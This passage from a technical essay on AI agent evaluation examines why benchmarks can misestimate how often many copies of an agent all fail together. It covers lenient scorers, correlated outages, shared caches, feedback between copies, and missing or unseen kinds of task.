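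Cleaning can also leave too few tasks to reliably include the ones an agent can't do. If 5% of real airline requests were impossible for an agent, a random sample of 26 would contain none of them 26% of the time.

### Lucky guesses and lenient scorers

Auditing only failures can reveal correct answers that a scorer rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, examined 150 recorded failures and sorted them into real agent failures, scorer errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence.

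Suppose a model cannot solve 10% of the items, and the scorer wrongly accepts each failed attempt with probability 0.001. The measured p on those items is 0.001 instead of 0. With 20 copies, those items add 9.8% to the measured R(k), close to the true 10%. They add only 3.7% with 1,000 copies, and about 1 in 200,000 with 10,000 copies. If every item has some rate of false acceptance, however small, measured pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

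*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) measured this rate for a program that scores generated images, by pairing images with unrelated prompts. The scorer accepted 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs. At that rate, a model that always fails a prompt would have a 7.7% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false acceptance, and using its 95% upper limit would raise the 7.7% to 31.6%. The test also gives little evidence about images that are nearly right, which are probably easier to accept by mistake.

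The same paper proposes counting an item as solved only after two successes, which cuts the 7.7% to about 0.3%. But this works only while false acceptances are rare at the chosen k. With 10,000 attempts, the scorer would wrongly accept at least two about 82% of the time. The rule also discards items that the model correctly solved only once.

Correct answers can also be lucky, as on the OMEGA probability problems described earlier. Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that pass@k at large k may reward guesses. To avoid this, *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed every multiple-choice question from its test set before computing pass@k, which left 114 problems.

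More trials won't help if the scorer accepts the same wrong behaviour every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks, for every k. On those tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database, for instance when the agent should refuse a refund. If an outage stopped every copy from acting, the measured R(k) would be 62% instead of 100%.

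### Good days and bad days

Even with a perfect scorer, trials collected together may share conditions that later copies won't. Suppose p is 0.9 on every item on a normal day and 0.1 on a bad day, when a server is overloaded or a tool keeps failing, and that 5% of days are bad. If eight copies attempt one item on the same randomly chosen day, they all fail with probability

0.95 × 0.1^8 + 0.05 × 0.9^8 = 2.2%.

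An evaluator who runs every trial on one day will estimate R(8) as 1 in 100 million if the day is normal and 43% if it is bad. Running more trials on the same day will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Spreading the trials over many days is not enough by itself. Suppose the evaluator runs each item once a day and pools the results. Average success is 0.86, and the trials on an item are independent because each has its own day. The estimate of R(8) is therefore 0.14^8, or about 1 in 7 million. This is correct for eight copies run on eight different days, but far too low for eight run on the same day.

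To estimate the 2.2%, the evaluator has to run several trials per item on each of many days and record the dates. Each combination of item and day has its own p, and R(8) is the average of (1 − p)^8 over the combinations. The evaluator needs many days because ten have a 60% chance of including no bad day, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

It is unclear how common such days are. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the connection to the model slows down when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure the effect. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) disrupted agents' tools with timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. Performance fell by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for one that reflects on its mistakes. But a real outage affects all the copies at once, whereas these faults hit individual tool calls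 at random, which lowers p without making copies fail together.

Comparing run averages is a partial check. If trials are independent given p, the average over 500 items has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 percentage points, and ten runs would typically span no more than about 7. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified, which are within that limit and so are no evidence that conditions on some days lowered results across the whole benchmark. But run averages can miss a fault that affects only a few items. If a service needed by 2% of the items went down, the average would drop by at most 2 points, yet every copy would fail on those items. An evaluator could detect this by checking whether an item's failures cluster on particular dates. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating evaluations over time, because databases, tools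 and interfaces change after the first test.

### Shared caches, seeds and notes

Copies can also depend on each other within a single day. Liu lists reused server state, feedback between calls and correlated random sampling as ways to break conditional independence, and tests one of them on 128 mathematics problems. A cache stored each fresh answer and returned it three times, so the first two answers to a problem always agreed. This shrank the calculated range for majority-vote accuracy to a single value, which was off by up to 0.78 percentage points.

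The effect on joint failure can be much larger. On benchmark A, p is 0.9 for every item. If a cache returns the first answer in all eight trials, the model fails all eight on 10% of the items, and the results look exactly like benchmark B's. Reusing one random seed has the same effect if nothing else varies. An evaluation can also understate joint failure in deployment. An evaluator might use fresh seeds and correctly find that R(8) is 1 in 100 million, but if the company deploying the model then switched on a cache to save money, its eight copies would all fail together 10% of the time.

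Feedback between copies can make them all fail together more often without changing any copy's success rate. Suppose ten copies work on an item with p = 0.5, and each of the last nine adopts the first copy's answer half the time and otherwise works alone. Every copy still succeeds half the time, but the probability that all ten fail is 0.5 × 0.75^9, or 3.8%, compared with 0.1% if they never communicated. An evaluator can't detect this by testing copies one at a time and would have to run the whole team repeatedly and count how often all ten fail.

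### Kinds of task the benchmark lacks

The joint failure rate depends on how often each kind of item occurs. If kind j makes up a share s_j of the items and has its own joint failure rate R_j(k), then

R(k) = s_1·R_1(k) + s_2·R_2(k) + …

Benchmark designers choose these shares, sometimes indirectly. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to three benchmarks with 132, 66 and 124 tasks. Each task that always scores zero therefore raises the index's lowest possible R(k) by 0.5 percentage points if it is in the smallest benchmark, and by about half as much if it is in either of the others.

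Technical difficulties can also change the mix of tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems may be no harder than the rest. But if a model would always fail them, its R(k) on the full benchmark could not fall below 4.6%, whatever its results on the other 477.

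A random sample of items may miss a rare kind of task. If that kind makes up a share s of all tasks, a sample of M items contains none of it with probability (1 − s)^M. For s = 0.1% and M = 500, this is 61%. If every copy fails on that kind, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the true R(k) for every k, which could be most of the joint failure among a million copies. If the sample contains none of these tasks, running a million trials on each of the 500 items would not detect the failures. An evaluator needs about 3,000 randomly drawn items to have a 95% chance of including at least one such task.

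The same kind of task can also be easier on a benchmark than at work. When OpenAI tested frontier models for recall of SWE-bench Verified, every one could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, which wouldn't help it fix a new bug. Changes to how tasks were presented, such as paraphrasing, distracting details and corrections partway through, also lowered average success in Gupta's tests from 96.9% to 88.1%.

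An evaluator can correct much of this if they know which kinds of task occur and how often. Suppose half of a benchmark is routine work, with an R(20) of 1%, and half is unusual work, with an R(20) of 40%. Its overall R(20) is 20.5%. If only 5% of a company's tasks are unusual, reweighting to match that mix gives 3.0%. Usage records can show how common each kind of task is. For example, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses the mix of tasks in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Such records may underrepresent the hardest work, since users may stop asking for things that never succeed.

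Reweighting can't help with a kind of task that has no items in the benchmark, but the evaluator can collect some on purpose. For a kind with a 0.1% share, 100 targeted items would measure its R(20) with a standard error of at most 5 points, which adds at most 0.005 points of error to the overall rate. Finding 100 such items by random sampling would take about 100,000 draws.

Kinds that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, but an evaluator can estimate how common they are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating what share of a population belongs to unseen species from the number of species seen exactly once. If an evaluator sorts 500 randomly chosen work requests into kinds and 15 are the only one of their kind, unseen kinds make up roughly 3% of requests. R(k) could then be up to about 3 points higher than the known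 kinds imply, for any number of copies.
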